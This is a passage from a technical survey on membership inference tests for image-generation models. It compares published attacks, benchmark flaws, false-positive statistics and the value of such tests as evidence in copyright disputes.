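The corrections above reduce variation unrelated to membership. They can't help if the model's errors carry almost no information about membership, as seems to be the case for the original Stable Diffusion. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, argue that for such models the tester should perturb the text, not the image.

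Researchers give three reasons why disturbing the image reveals so little. Large models rarely memorize individual images from their original training data. The autoencoder smooths away small changes to an image before the diffusion model receives it. The random noise added during sampling then hides most of the changes that remain. The last reason does not apply to DDIM inversion, which adds no random noise.

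Qi and colleagues also argue formally that the encoder shrinks any change to the image and so limits the model's response. This argument is not convincing on its own, because multiplying every latent by 100 and rescaling the model to match would make the changes to the latents 100 times larger without altering what the model had learned. The experiments better support the diagnosis.

Text embeddings stay free of noise throughout generation. Qi and colleagues suggest that training ties a whole neighbourhood of similar captions to a member image, so that a slightly different caption still leads to it. Their test, SD-MIA, needs only the ability to send prompts and receive pictures:

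1. Take the image's caption, or have a captioning model write one.
2. Have a language model rewrite the caption in three ways, changing the wording, the style or the subject. Reject rewrites whose embeddings are too far from the original's.
3. Generate ten pictures from each rewritten caption.
4. Compare each picture with the disputed image, using embeddings of the images and of machine-written descriptions of them.
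5. Average the best matches for each kind of rewrite and combine the results.
6. Subtract the corresponding score for the original caption.

Changing the caption should hardly affect the similarity for a member but should lower it for a non-member. This reasoning has a gap, because Qi and colleagues also argue that the model can practically never reproduce a non-member, even from its own caption, which would leave little similarity to lose. They do report that small direct changes to the text embedding barely affected how often the model reproduced members but sharply reduced the rate for non-members.

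The next table compares SD-MIA with earlier tests. Qi and colleagues used LAION-mi for version 1.4. For version 3.5, they took members from LAION-2B and non-members from photographs posted on Flickr since January 2025.

| Test | AUC, version 1.4 | TPR at 5% FPR, version 1.4 | AUC, version 3.5 | TPR at 5% FPR, version 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.529 | 6.5% | 0.421 | 1.2% |
| SecMI | 0.555 | 5.1% | 0.347 | 2.1% |
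| PIA | 0.495 | 6.5% | 0.506 | 2.4% |
| Degrade-Restore-Compare | 0.558 | 9.1% | 0.604 | 12.5% |
| Pang and Wang's test | 0.610 | 14.4% | 0.467 | 1.5% |
| SD-MIA | 0.662 | 15.8% | 0.669 | 18.3% |

The loss, SecMI and PIA are close to chance on version 1.4, as Lian and colleagues also found. Degrade-Restore-Compare, which had an AUC of 0.989 on a small model of faces, does little better. SD-MIA has the highest AUC, but at a false positive rate of 5% it finds fewer than one member in six. Its lead over Pang and Wang's test at that rate is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

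The version 3.5 results are less reliable. SecMI's AUC of 0.347 means the non-members usually had lower errors than the members. Reversing the score would give 0.653, almost as high as SD-MIA's 0.669, so the two groups probably differ in some way other than membership. Qi and colleagues checked for this with a classifier on image embeddings. The classifier was right only 51.8% of the time, but such embeddings may miss differences in sharpness or compression.

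SD-MIA reportedly outperformed an earlier test on the closed systems DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Those comparisons treat LAION images as members, but outsiders cannot confirm that the companies trained on those images.

SD-MIA probably also produces false positives. Most rewordings of a caption about the Eiffel Tower still produce the Eiffel Tower, so an unseen photograph of it could keep a high similarity, as a member would. Qi and colleagues do not report false positive rates for common subjects, so a tester should measure them on recent photographs of the same subject.

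The test becomes much more accurate when applied to a collection of images. Combining the scores of 30 images that were either all members or all non-members gave an AUC above 0.95. This could help a photographer with a large portfolio, but combining scores also adds up any bias they share. Thirty unseen photographs of famous landmarks might be mistaken for training images because each one scores a little too high.

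## Choosing a threshold and testing it on realistic data

To turn a score into a yes-or-no test, the tester needs a threshold, which must be set using images whose membership is already known. The error rates measured on those images apply to a disputed image only if it resembles them. They show how well the test detects membership only if the members and non-members are otherwise alike. Many of the best results for diffusion models come from over-trained models or from test images that don't meet this last condition.

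### A procedure for setting and checking the threshold

1. Collect known members. If the training set is public, sample from it. If a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, fine-tune the public model on half of a similar collection and develop the test on that substitute.
2. Collect non-members from the same source, with the same mix of subjects, dates, resolutions, file compression and caption styles. Discard any that have a near-duplicate in the training set.
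3. Divide both groups at random into a validation set and a test set.
4. On the validation set, choose the score, noise level, prompt and distance measure, and find out whether a low or a high score indicates a member. Then set the threshold. With 2,500 non-members and a 1% limit, the threshold may flag 25 of them.
5. Apply that threshold to the test set once, and report both the true and the false positive rate.
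6. Train an ordinary image classifier on the validation set to tell members from non-members without using the diffusion model, and try it on the test set. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ in kind.
7. Score the disputed image with the same settings.

Published evaluations often skip the blind test in step 5. Rao and colleagues, for example, define a test's accuracy as its accuracy at the best possible threshold, but nobody could know that threshold in advance.

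Step 6 can show that the two groups differ, but not how much that difference helps the score separate them. To measure that, the tester can compute the same score with a comparable model that was trained on neither group. If the score still separates the groups, that separation is not due to membership.

### How many non-members the test needs

Suppose the true false positive rate is p and the tester scores n independent non-members. The chance that none of them falls beyond the threshold is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none does, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The upper limit is therefore

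p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Non-members scored, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test that flags none of 50 non-members could still wrongly flag one unseen image in 17. Supporting a claimed false-positive rate of 1% takes about 300 non-members with no errors. These limits hold only if the tester fixed the score and its settings beforehand, because someone who tries 20 settings and reports the one with the fewest errors has in effect run 20 tests.

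Larger samples still leave some uncertainty. If a threshold flags 25 of 2,500 non-members, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.65% to 1.5%.

### Searching a large collection

Whether a 1% false positive rate is strict enough depends on what fraction of the tested images are members. For example, a picture agency might test a million images, 1% of which were in the training set, using a test with a TPR of 20% at 1% FPR.

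| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Non-members | 990,000 | 9,900 |

Only 2,000 of the 11,900 flagged images, or 17%, are members. If half the million had been members, the same test would have flagged 100,000 members and 5,000 non-members, and 95% of the flags would have been right. The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR / FPR

A flag from this test multiplies the odds by 20. Starting from 1 to 99, that gives 20 to 99.

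For 95% of the agency's flags to be right at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing roughly 28,000 non-members with no false flags, and most studies of diffusion models have used far fewer.

### Two flaws in earlier evaluations

*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways researchers had made membership inference too easy. Some fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small dataset, so the model overfitted the training images. Others used the model without fine-tuning but took the non-members from a different collection than the members, so a score could separate the two groups using differences between the collections.

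*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) found the same two problems in a wider set of studies. It reviewed the experiments behind four attacks, and every one had over-training, distribution shift or both. The small models were trained for at least 300 passes over their images, whereas developers of large models usually make one or two. The tests of Stable Diffusion v1.5 avoided over-training but compared members from LAION with non-members from COCO, whose photographs look very different.

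Over-training widens the gap in loss between members and non-members. Liang and You point out that after a single pass over the training data, the loss may vary randomly by more than that gap.

Distribution shift is harder to notice because the results look like those of a test that works. If COCO photographs are harder for the model to denoise than LAION images, a test will flag the LAION images even if the model never trained on them. The same test may then misclassify an unseen LAION image, a case much closer to a real dispute.

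### LAION-mi

Stable Diffusion's developers did not hold back a test set, so comparable non-members are not readily available. Dubiński and colleagues therefore assembled LAION-mi, a dataset of members and non-members. The members come from LAION Aesthetics v2 5+, a set of about 600 million images with English captions that scored above 5 on an automatic measure of visual appeal. Most of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training used this part of LAION. The non-members come from another part, whose captions LAION machine-translated into English from other languages, and must also score above 5.

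The same picture can occur on the web with captions in several languages, so many of these candidates might have been in the training set after all. For each of 160,000 candidates, Dubiński and colleagues retrieved up to 40 similar images from LAION and kept those with English captions. They discarded the candidate if its embedding was within a distance of 0.5 of any of theirs. This removed about three quarters of the candidates, many of them unnecessarily, since only about 8% of those at distances between 0.4 and 0.5 were duplicates. They then inspected 300 of the remaining images and found no duplicates, which by the formula above limits the share of duplicates to about 1%.

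The translated captions were a second problem, because a simple classifier could tell members from non-members with 90% accuracy from the captions alone. To remove this difference, Dubiński and colleagues trained a classifier on the caption embeddings, kept only the members it mistook for non-members, trained another on the filtered data, and repeated the process three times. They sampled about 5 million members to obtain 40,000 that every classifier got wrong. A new classifier then performed close to chance on both captions and images.

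The selection keeps only the fewer than 1% of members whose captions resemble machine translations, so they may not represent the training set well. The non-members have no near-duplicates in the training data, but some of the members probably do, since about 30% of the English part of LAION consisted of duplicates in an earlier count. The duplicates should make members easier to detect, so the benchmark probably favours the tests slightly.

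LAION distributes links rather than images, which could make the measured TPR too low. A linked image may have changed or disappeared before the developers downloaded it, so a few of the supposed members may never have been in the training set. Dubiński and colleagues found that about 10% of the links were dead when they tried them. Even if a tenth of the members were mislabelled, a measured TPR of 2.5% would correspond to a true TPR of less than 3%.

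### Attack results on LAION-mi

Dubiński and colleagues ran the same scores on the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, using LAION-mi, and on a copy they fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures, with another 200 as non-members. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, where random guessing would give a TPR of 1%.

| Score | Original model, LAION-mi | Fine-tuned model, Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at t = 100 | 1.9% | 80.9% |
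| Loss, mismatched noise levels | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| Latent reconstruction error, partial denoising | 2.4% | 99.5% |
| Pixel reconstruction error, partial denoising | 1.8% | 25.4% |
| Latent distance to an image generated from the caption | 0.9% | 7.2% |
| Pixel distance to an image generated from the caption | 0.4% | 12.0% |

The score with mismatched levels gives the network a heavily noised latent labelled as lightly noised, and the reverse. Partial denoising adds moderate noise to the latent, removes it step by step, and measures how far the result is from the original. It is the closest score in the table to an inversion round trip, although it adds random noise where DDIM inversion would compute the noise. Partial denoising identifies nearly every member of the fine-tuning set and almost none of the original training set.

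The figures for the original model are averages over 100 random subsets, each with 500 members and 500 non-members. The standard deviation between subsets was about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points for the best scores, so the differences among those scores mean little. For some methods, the choice of images changed the result almost tenfold. A researcher who tested a single small subset could have reported a much better attack without doing anything improper.

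### CopyMark's five setups

Liang and You built the CopyMark benchmark from five combinations of model, members and non-members. Two repeat the flawed designs of earlier studies to check that the attacks work as published. The other three use models whose developers trained on each image once.

| Setup | Model | Members | Non-members | Training images | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Latent diffusion model | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | 50,000 | 500 |
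| COCO | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | COCO | about 600 million | 1 |
| LAION-mi | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | LAION-mi non-members | about 600 million | 1 |
| CommonCanvas | CommonCanvas-XL-C | CommonCatalog | COCO | about 2.5 million | 1 |
| Kohaku | Kohaku-XL-Epsilon | HakuBooru | HakuBooru | about 5.2 million | 1 |

CommonCanvas-XL-C has the architecture of SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, and was trained on images with Creative Commons licences. Kohaku-XL-Epsilon is SDXL fine-tuned with one pass over comic-style drawings from the HakuBooru collection. The non-members came from the rest of that collection.

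For each setup, Liang and You drew a validation set of 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members and a separate test set of the same size. They tested three loss-based attacks (SecMI, PIA and PFAMI). PFAMI compares an image's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies. They also tested two versions of GSA, which trains a classifier on the gradients an image produces in the model's weights.

### Checking the groups without the model

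CopyMark checks for distribution shift in two ways. The first computes CLIP embeddings, which represent an image's content as a list of numbers, compresses them to three dimensions, and looks for the plane that best separates members from non-members. The second trains an image classifier on the validation set and applies it to the test set. The table gives the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members, calculated from the published rates. Chance is 50%.

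| Setup | Embedding check | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 94% | 99% |
| COCO | 85% (validation set) | 89% |
| LAION-mi | 52% | 53% |
| CommonCanvas | 58% | 86% |
| Kohaku | 56% | 56% |

Both checks reveal a distribution shift in the two older designs, but they disagree about CommonCanvas. Liang and You call its shift minor because of the embedding check. However, a classifier that never uses the diffusion model classifies 86% of the test images correctly, almost as many as for COCO. Compressing the embeddings to three dimensions probably discarded the differences that the classifier detected. A tester should therefore train a full image classifier and not rely on embeddings alone.

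The Kohaku groups also differ a little, although they come from the same collection. With 5,000 test images, chance would rarely produce an accuracy more than 1.5 points above 50%. One possible explanation is that the model's developer did not choose the training images at random. The difference is smaller still on LAION-mi. Qi (2026), in the supplement to the SD-MIA paper, reports 53.3% there for a classifier that uses uncompressed embeddings.

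These checks look only at images. A text-to-image model also receives captions, so a full check would train a classifier on those as well.

### How the attacks performed

On the validation sets, the three loss-based attacks had the following AUC and, in brackets, TPR at 1% FPR.

| Attack | Faces | COCO | LAION-mi | CommonCanvas | Kohaku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.613 (7.3%) | 0.699 (28.9%) | 0.523 (1.3%) | 0.500 (0.9%) | 0.501 (1.2%) |
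| PIA | 0.625 (2.3%) | 0.762 (31.2%) | 0.535 (1.3%) | 0.518 (1.2%) | 0.505 (0.8%) |
| PFAMI | 0.917 (49.9%) | 0.587 (21.2%) | 0.510 (1.6%) | 0.503 (1.2%) | 0.498 (1.0%) |

The Faces and COCO results roughly match those in the original papers, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the failures elsewhere. The clearest comparison is between COCO and LAION-mi, because both setups use the same model and draw their members from LAION. When non-members from LAION replace those from COCO, PIA's TPR falls from 31.2% to 1.3%.

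Liang and You then applied the 1% thresholds to the test sets. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Method | Faces | COCO | LAION-mi | CommonCanvas | Kohaku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 7.0% / 0.8% | 31.0% / 0.8% | 1.1% / 0.9% | 0.8% / 0.6% | 1.2% / 0.0% |
| PIA | 2.5% / 1.0% | 34.2% / 1.1% | 1.2% / 0.9% | 1.7% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 50.2% / 1.9% | 20.7% / 0.7% | 1.0% / 1.1% | 2.1% / 1.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
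| GSA, version 1 | 95.2% / 1.2% | 85.9% / 9.7% | 70.2% / 27.0% | 89.1% / 31.3% | 56.7% / 41.9% |
| GSA, version 2 | 94.9% / 1.3% | 85.6% / 8.4% | 66.8% / 27.4% | 88.8% / 10.5% | 55.4% / 42.9% |
| Image classifier | 99.3% / 0.9% | 90.0% / 11.6% | 45.9% / 39.4% | 88.0% / 15.6% | 42.0% / 30.6% |

The thresholds for the loss-based attacks mostly carry over. The largest exception is PFAMI on faces, which flagged 48 of 2,500 non-members instead of the intended 25. On the three models trained for one pass, these attacks have low false positive rates but find hardly any members.

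GSA fails in a more dangerous way. On the validation sets, both versions had an AUC of 1.000 and found every member at a 1% false positive rate, because GSA's classifier had been trained on those same images. On new images from LAION-mi, the false positive rate was 27%, when someone who had seen only the validation results would have expected 1%.

GSA's results on LAION-mi are still well above chance and better than the image classifier's, so gradients may contain some information about membership even after one pass. But if GSA gives the model the captions, it may instead be detecting remaining differences between original and translated captions, which the image classifier cannot detect. On CommonCanvas, the image classifier does about as well as GSA, so GSA's success there is not evidence that it detects membership.

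The CommonCanvas results are also weaker evidence against the loss-based attacks than Liang and You suggest. A distribution shift between members and non-members can hide a real signal as well as create a false one, for instance if the members are harder to denoise than the COCO photographs. The failures on LAION-mi and Kohaku are better evidence, because the members and non-members in those datasets are more alike.

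(Liang and You describe themselves as the first to report these flaws and write that the LAION-mi paper ran no attacks. It did run attacks, and it had named both flaws a year earlier.)

### Later evaluations

None of the researchers whose attacks CopyMark tested appears to have published a reply. *CDI Copyrighted Data Identification in Diffusion Models* (Dubinski, 2025) still describes realistic membership tests on large diffusion models as very challenging, partly because training one substitute for Stable Diffusion would cost about $600,000.

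Newer tests have done only slightly better on pre-training data. SD-MIA, the caption-rewording test, reached an AUC of 0.67 on Stable Diffusion v3.5. Qi also applied it to Infinity, a recent image generator that is not a diffusion model, where its AUC was 0.587 and its TPR at 1% FPR was 6.2% (± 3.4 points). The inversion scores cannot be computed for such a model because it has no noise levels to invert through.

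Qi and colleagues also object to using COCO photographs as non-members for models trained on LAION, because the two collections differ in the objects they show and in how detailed their captions are. Yet researchers test many new attacks only on models trained on standard research datasets, which avoids the question. Do and Alabi did this with DIME, two years after CopyMark.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained for one pass

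The picture is very different for a fine-tuned model whose base model is public. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* tests the correction with a second model in its simplest form:

score = log(loss on the fine-tuned model) − log(loss on the base model)

Both losses use no caption and the same noise, at a level where ᾱₜ is about 0.73. The two log-losses had a correlation of 0.989 across COCO images, so nearly all their variation came from how hard each image was to denoise. Subtracting one log-loss from the other removes that variation.

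| Fine-tuning data | Members | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, 2 evaluations | TPR at 1% FPR, 20 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 0.994 | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| COCO | 2,500 | 0.999 | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| Flickr | 10,000 | 0.998 | 96.9% | 99.8% |

(The AUC is for two evaluations.) These are easily the strongest results for a realistic case, and distribution shift cannot explain them, because members and non-members come from the same collection. Fine-tuning made roughly 20 to 80 passes over the images, depending on whether a training step is counted as one image or four. A test called CLiD, which compares an image's loss with and without its original caption, found 44.0% of the COCO members without using the base model. The best score that used neither the base model nor a caption found 29.2%, on a model fine-tuned for three times as many steps.

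That score, called TSC, compares an image's log-loss at one noise level with the average of its log-losses at a lighter and a heavier level. The noise levels were chosen on separate shadow models, not on the evaluation images. The paper also reports results for small pixel models trained for half as long. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on CIFAR-10.

| Score | About 4,000 passes | About 2,000 passes |
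|---|---|---|
| Loss | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| SecMI | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| TSC | 62.3% | 20.6% |

Each score loses more than half its detections, even though 2,000 passes is far more training than any large model receives. Results from models trained this long cannot be confidently extrapolated to models trained for a single pass.

How often a model trained on each image therefore matters more than whether its developer calls it fine-tuned. Kohaku-XL-Epsilon is a fine-tuned model, but it made only one pass over 5.2 million drawings, and the loss-based attacks could not tell its training images from other images. Its base model, SDXL, is public, so someone could run the log-loss comparison on Kohaku-XL-Epsilon to find out whether the method works after one pass or only after many. Nobody appears to have done so.

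In a single pass over LAION, a model trains hundreds of times on a photograph that occurs there hundreds of times. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has memorized some pictures of this kind, and Jiang and colleagues' perturbed round trip found nearly all the memorized images in their main test. CopyMark and LAION-mi measure detection on randomly drawn members, few of which are likely to be so heavily duplicated. A tester can therefore reasonably look for memorized images when a model was trained for one pass, but no published inversion score identifies ordinary members of such a model's training set at a useful rate.

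## What a positive result can establish in a dispute

Suppose a photographer finds that one of her pictures has an unusually low inversion error on a published model, and she wants to convince a court that the developer trained the model on it. She has to show that a model not trained on the picture would be unlikely to give it such a low error. Evidence that the test works well on average is not enough to show this.

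Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership score can show this for a large commercial model. Their argument has three premises:

1. A convincing proof needs an upper limit on the false positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the picture.
2. That rate concerns models trained without the picture.
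3. Nobody can obtain such models, because outsiders know neither the rest of the training set nor the exact training procedure, and retraining a large model costs too much.

To make the rate precise, they imagine a developer who has collected a training set D that includes the picture x, and who tosses a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The false positive rate is then

FPR = Pr[score(f, x) is below the threshold], where f is a model trained on D without x

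In a dispute over one image, the relevant false positive rate is how often models trained without that image would still test positive for it. Published tests of inversion scores instead score many images on one model and measure how often the unseen ones test positive. The two rates can differ widely. In Zhang and colleagues' example, models trained without an image x give it a loss of 0, which counts as a positive, half the time and a loss of 1 otherwise, while every other unseen image always has a loss of 1. Scoring the other images suggests a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for x is 50%.

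### Testing the premises

A court can weigh a score alongside emails or download logs, so the score need not be conclusive. But the court still needs an upper limit on the test's false positive rate. If a test detects 20% of training images, a positive result is useful evidence at a false positive rate of 1% but worthless at 20%.

Zhang and colleagues themselves give a way to bound the false positive rate without retraining any models, so the claim that the rate must concern retrained models is too strict. Suppose the owner draws x at random from a set of candidates before publishing it, and the test flags x if its error is among the k lowest in the set. For any fixed model, at most k candidates can rank that low. If the model did not depend on the draw, the false positive rate is therefore at most k divided by the number of candidates.

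Photographs taken after the model's release may differ systematically from the disputed picture in subject, camera or file format. Comparing pictures published just before and just after the developer's stated cutoff date reduces this problem, but covers only pictures from that short period. The stated date may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected pictures from the relevant website years earlier. Comparison with later photographs can expose a false positive if they score as low as the disputed picture, but higher scores do not prove that the picture was in the training set.

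The premise that suitable models are unavailable is strong for large models. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* that training one substitute for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters would take more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The premise is much weaker for a small fine-tuned model whose base model is public, because the photographer could fine-tune several copies of the base on similar pictures, with and without hers, and see how the score varies. She would still have to guess what else was in the fine-tuning set.

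If a court ordered the developer to hand over the training set, the photographer could search it for her picture and would not need the inversion-error score. Chen's *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* proposes estimating after the fact how much including or excluding one image changes a model's output. Anyone relying on such estimates for an error rate would first have to check them against models retrained without the image.

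*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead limit the expected share of wrong accusations among all the items a test flags. With a limit of 5%, about five of 100 flagged pictures could be wrong, with no way to tell which ones. These methods also need a good model of how non-members score, which is difficult to obtain without the training set, according to the first paper.

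The owner must also decide whether she is trying to prove that the developer used her exact file or just some copy of it. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), adding near-duplicates of a text to the training data raised the rate at which a test wrongly flagged the text itself as training data from 1.40% to 81.00%. If the near-duplicates of her photograph are resaved copies, showing that the developer used one of them may be enough for her. If they are other people's shots of the same scene, the accusation is false.

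A dispute also gives both sides a reason to manipulate the test. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant data that makes a test flag a work the developer never used. For language models, *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that a developer can weaken the signal by paraphrasing texts before training on them.

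### Planting marker images

Drawing an image at random before publication is something an owner can do on purpose. Zhang and colleagues' example is a random string hidden in the code of a news page. For images, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 images by one random process, such as patterns of coloured tiles.
2. Draw one at random and publish it with the portfolio. Leave a record of the draw and all 1,000 images with someone both sides trust.
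3. Keep the other 999 private.
4. When the model appears, compute the inversion error of all 1,000 and find the rank of the published one.

If the model did not train on the published marker, the chance that the marker's inversion score ranks among the ten lowest is at most 1%. Simple images and common subjects do not bias this result, because every candidate was equally likely to be published. An inversion score can therefore be reliable evidence that a model trained on a marker, even when it would not be for a photograph.

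The guarantee fails if publishing the marker affects other training data, for instance because people repost or write about it, so the marker should be something only a data-collecting program is likely to pick up. It must also pass the developer's filters. A tile pattern might be excluded from a dataset filtered for visual appeal, such as LAION Aesthetics.

One marker would seldom be enough for a model trained in a single pass. Suppose the score has an AUC of 0.55 for markers, which is typical of the weak results on such models. A published marker would rank, on average, 45% of the way up its set instead of 50%. If the owner plants many markers, each drawn from its own set, she can test their average rank. She would need about 180 markers for a 50% chance of a result significant at the 1% level.

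A positive result on planted markers shows that the developer trained on the markers, and so probably collected images from the pages that carried them. It does not show that a particular photograph on those pages passed the filters. It also gives no evidence about pictures that developers collected before the owner began planting markers.

A watermark spreads the marker through the works themselves. *SpectralCanary* (2026) adds faint, coarse patterns to images and looks for traces of them in generated pictures, so it needs no access to noise predictions. Its test compares scores for 30 pictures from the suspect model with scores for 300 from a model trained on clean data. Such a clean model was easy to make in an experiment with small fine-tuned models, but Zhang and colleagues say nobody has one for a large commercial model. A watermark based on a randomly chosen secret key removes the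 need for a clean model, because the owner can compare the key she used with keys she did not use.

### Reproducing the picture

If a short prompt makes the model output a near-exact copy of a detailed photograph, coincidence is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough limit:

FPR ≲ number of prompts tried / number of equally plausible outputs

A caption such as "a woman at a market" fits an enormous number of different photographs, so trying a few thousand prompts barely raises the chance of matching a particular one by coincidence. A limit on the number of prompts is much less reassuring for a plain logo, which a model might produce without having copied it.

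The prompt must not contain the answer, which rules out regenerating a picture from its own inverted noise, however good the copy looks.

Loose resemblance between a picture and a model's output does not show that the model memorized the picture. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested a method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 that ranks a picture against random pictures by its similarity to what the model generates from its caption. The method wrongly classified 596 of 2,365 control pictures as memorized. A caption describes its picture, so the output resembles that picture more than a random one even without memorization. A fair comparison would use other pictures that fit the same caption.

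Few owners will get a near-exact copy of their picture from the model, since Stable Diffusion reproduced fewer than one in a thousand of even its most duplicated training images. An owner who does get one has strong evidence that the picture, or a near-duplicate of it, was in the training set, but not of which file the developer used or where it came from.

### Pooling many works

An agency or a prolific artist can combine weak scores from many pictures. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for doing this, designed to be run by a neutral arbitrator. The owner supplies published pictures, P, and unpublished pictures of the same kind, U.

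1. For each picture, compute several scores, including the loss at ten noise levels, SecMI and PIA. With access to the weights, add two more. One replaces the most influential fifth of the noised latent with fresh noise and measures how well the model restores it. The other adjusts the noised latent for five optimization steps, and records the remaining error and the size of the adjustment.
2. Divide the pictures into five parts. Train a logistic regression on four parts to tell P from U, and use it to score the fifth. Repeat until every picture has a score.
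3. Compare the average scores with a one-sided Welch's t-test, and report use of the pictures if the p-value is below 0.01.

With m for the mean score, s for its standard deviation and n for the number of pictures, the test statistic is

t = (m_P − m_U) / √(s_P²/n_P + s_U²/n_U)

The test statistic's denominator shrinks as the number of pictures grows, so even a slight difference between the groups eventually becomes statistically significant. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation has a 50% chance of being detected with about 1,100 pictures in each group.

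The table shows how many published pictures the test needed. It also needed an equal number of unpublished ones. The number of passes over the training data is calculated from the published training settings.

| Model | Training data | Passes | Published pictures needed | Needed without gradients | Detection rate with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 170 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 19% |
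| U-ViT, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 400 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 53% |
| DiT, 256 pixels | ImageNet | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 85% |
| U-ViT, 512 pixels | ImageNet | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 59% |
| DiT, 512 pixels | ImageNet | 80 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 85% |
| U-ViT, no captions | COCO | 3,100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |
| U-ViT, captions | COCO | 3,100 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| U-ViT, captions, deeper | COCO | 3,100 | 70 | 70 | 100% |

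The figure of 70 in the paper's abstract comes from a small model trained for thousands of passes over 83,000 images. None of these models resembles Stable Diffusion, which was trained on most of its images only once or a few times, so the number needed there could be far higher. Better scores can reduce the number needed, however. Adding the caption-based score CLiD lowered it from 2,000 to 400 on the smaller DiT model.

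The test assumes that the published and unpublished pictures are independent draws from the same distribution, but artists do not choose what to publish at random. If the unpublished pictures are sketches or rejected shots, the regression can learn to recognize finished work, and that difference will show up in the t-test as evidence of training. A larger collection makes this mistake more likely.

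*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) shows how fragile the assumption is. In its experiment, a language model was fine-tuned on a random subset of one author's blog posts on similar topics. An earlier test of the same type still wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on posts outside that subset.

Zhang and colleagues add that publishing a work changes the other data a model trains on. In their example, an author draws the name of a Harry Potter book's hero from a list. A model that never trained on the book would still assign the published name a higher probability than the rejected ones, because thousands of other web pages mention it. Similarly, if a published photograph inspires imitations, a model that trained only on the imitations may have a lower inversion error on the original than on an unpublished photograph.

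Dubiński and colleagues checked for false positives by drawing both groups from the models' test sets, which guarantees that the groups are alike. The average p-value was between 0.38 and 0.40 on all eight models. That is far above the 0.01 threshold, but an average does not show how many individual trials fell below it. The average is also somewhat low, since valid p-values average at least 0.5 when there is no effect to detect. The check did not cover unpublished work chosen by an artist.

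A later method by Łapacz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CDI, needs no unpublished pictures, because they consider trustworthy ones rarely available in disputes. It uses a different type of generator to rework each disputed picture into a comparison image, then estimates what share of the disputed pictures the model was trained on. On the one diffusion model they tested, the estimate was off by an average of 22 to 28 percentage points, compared with 7 to 10 when they had real unseen images. They did not test the method on collections that the developer had not used at all, so an estimate of 25% does not rule out a true share of zero.

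A positive CDI result also does not identify which pictures were used for training. At most, it can support the claim that the developer used some of a collection. On some models, the test remained positive when more than half of the disputed pictures were non-members. *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used to train AI models* (Koltermann, 2025), an announcement from the research institute CISPA, nevertheless describes CDI as able to prove the use of "specific images".

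### What courts have considered

No reported court ruling seems to have weighed an inversion score or any other membership score for a diffusion model. It is unclear whether a regulator has considered one. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic relied on documents and admissions instead of technical analysis of the model.

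Proving use is difficult, though. Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders' Infringement Claims*, connects this difficulty with a federal judge's dismissal of a group of authors' direct infringement claim in August 2025. The nearest dispute over a technical test concerns language models. In August 2026, the legal news service Mealey's reported that a proposed class of authors had asked a federal judge in California not to exclude an expert who used one language model to test whether another had memorized their works (*Authors*, 2026). The report covers their request, not a ruling on it.

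Lawyers can also use research in court in ways its authors did not intend. Carlini (2025) writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright and generative AI* that lawyers cite his work on extracting training data to argue both for and against infringement. He wrote those papers about privacy, and their use in these cases worries him.

### Uses that do not require proof

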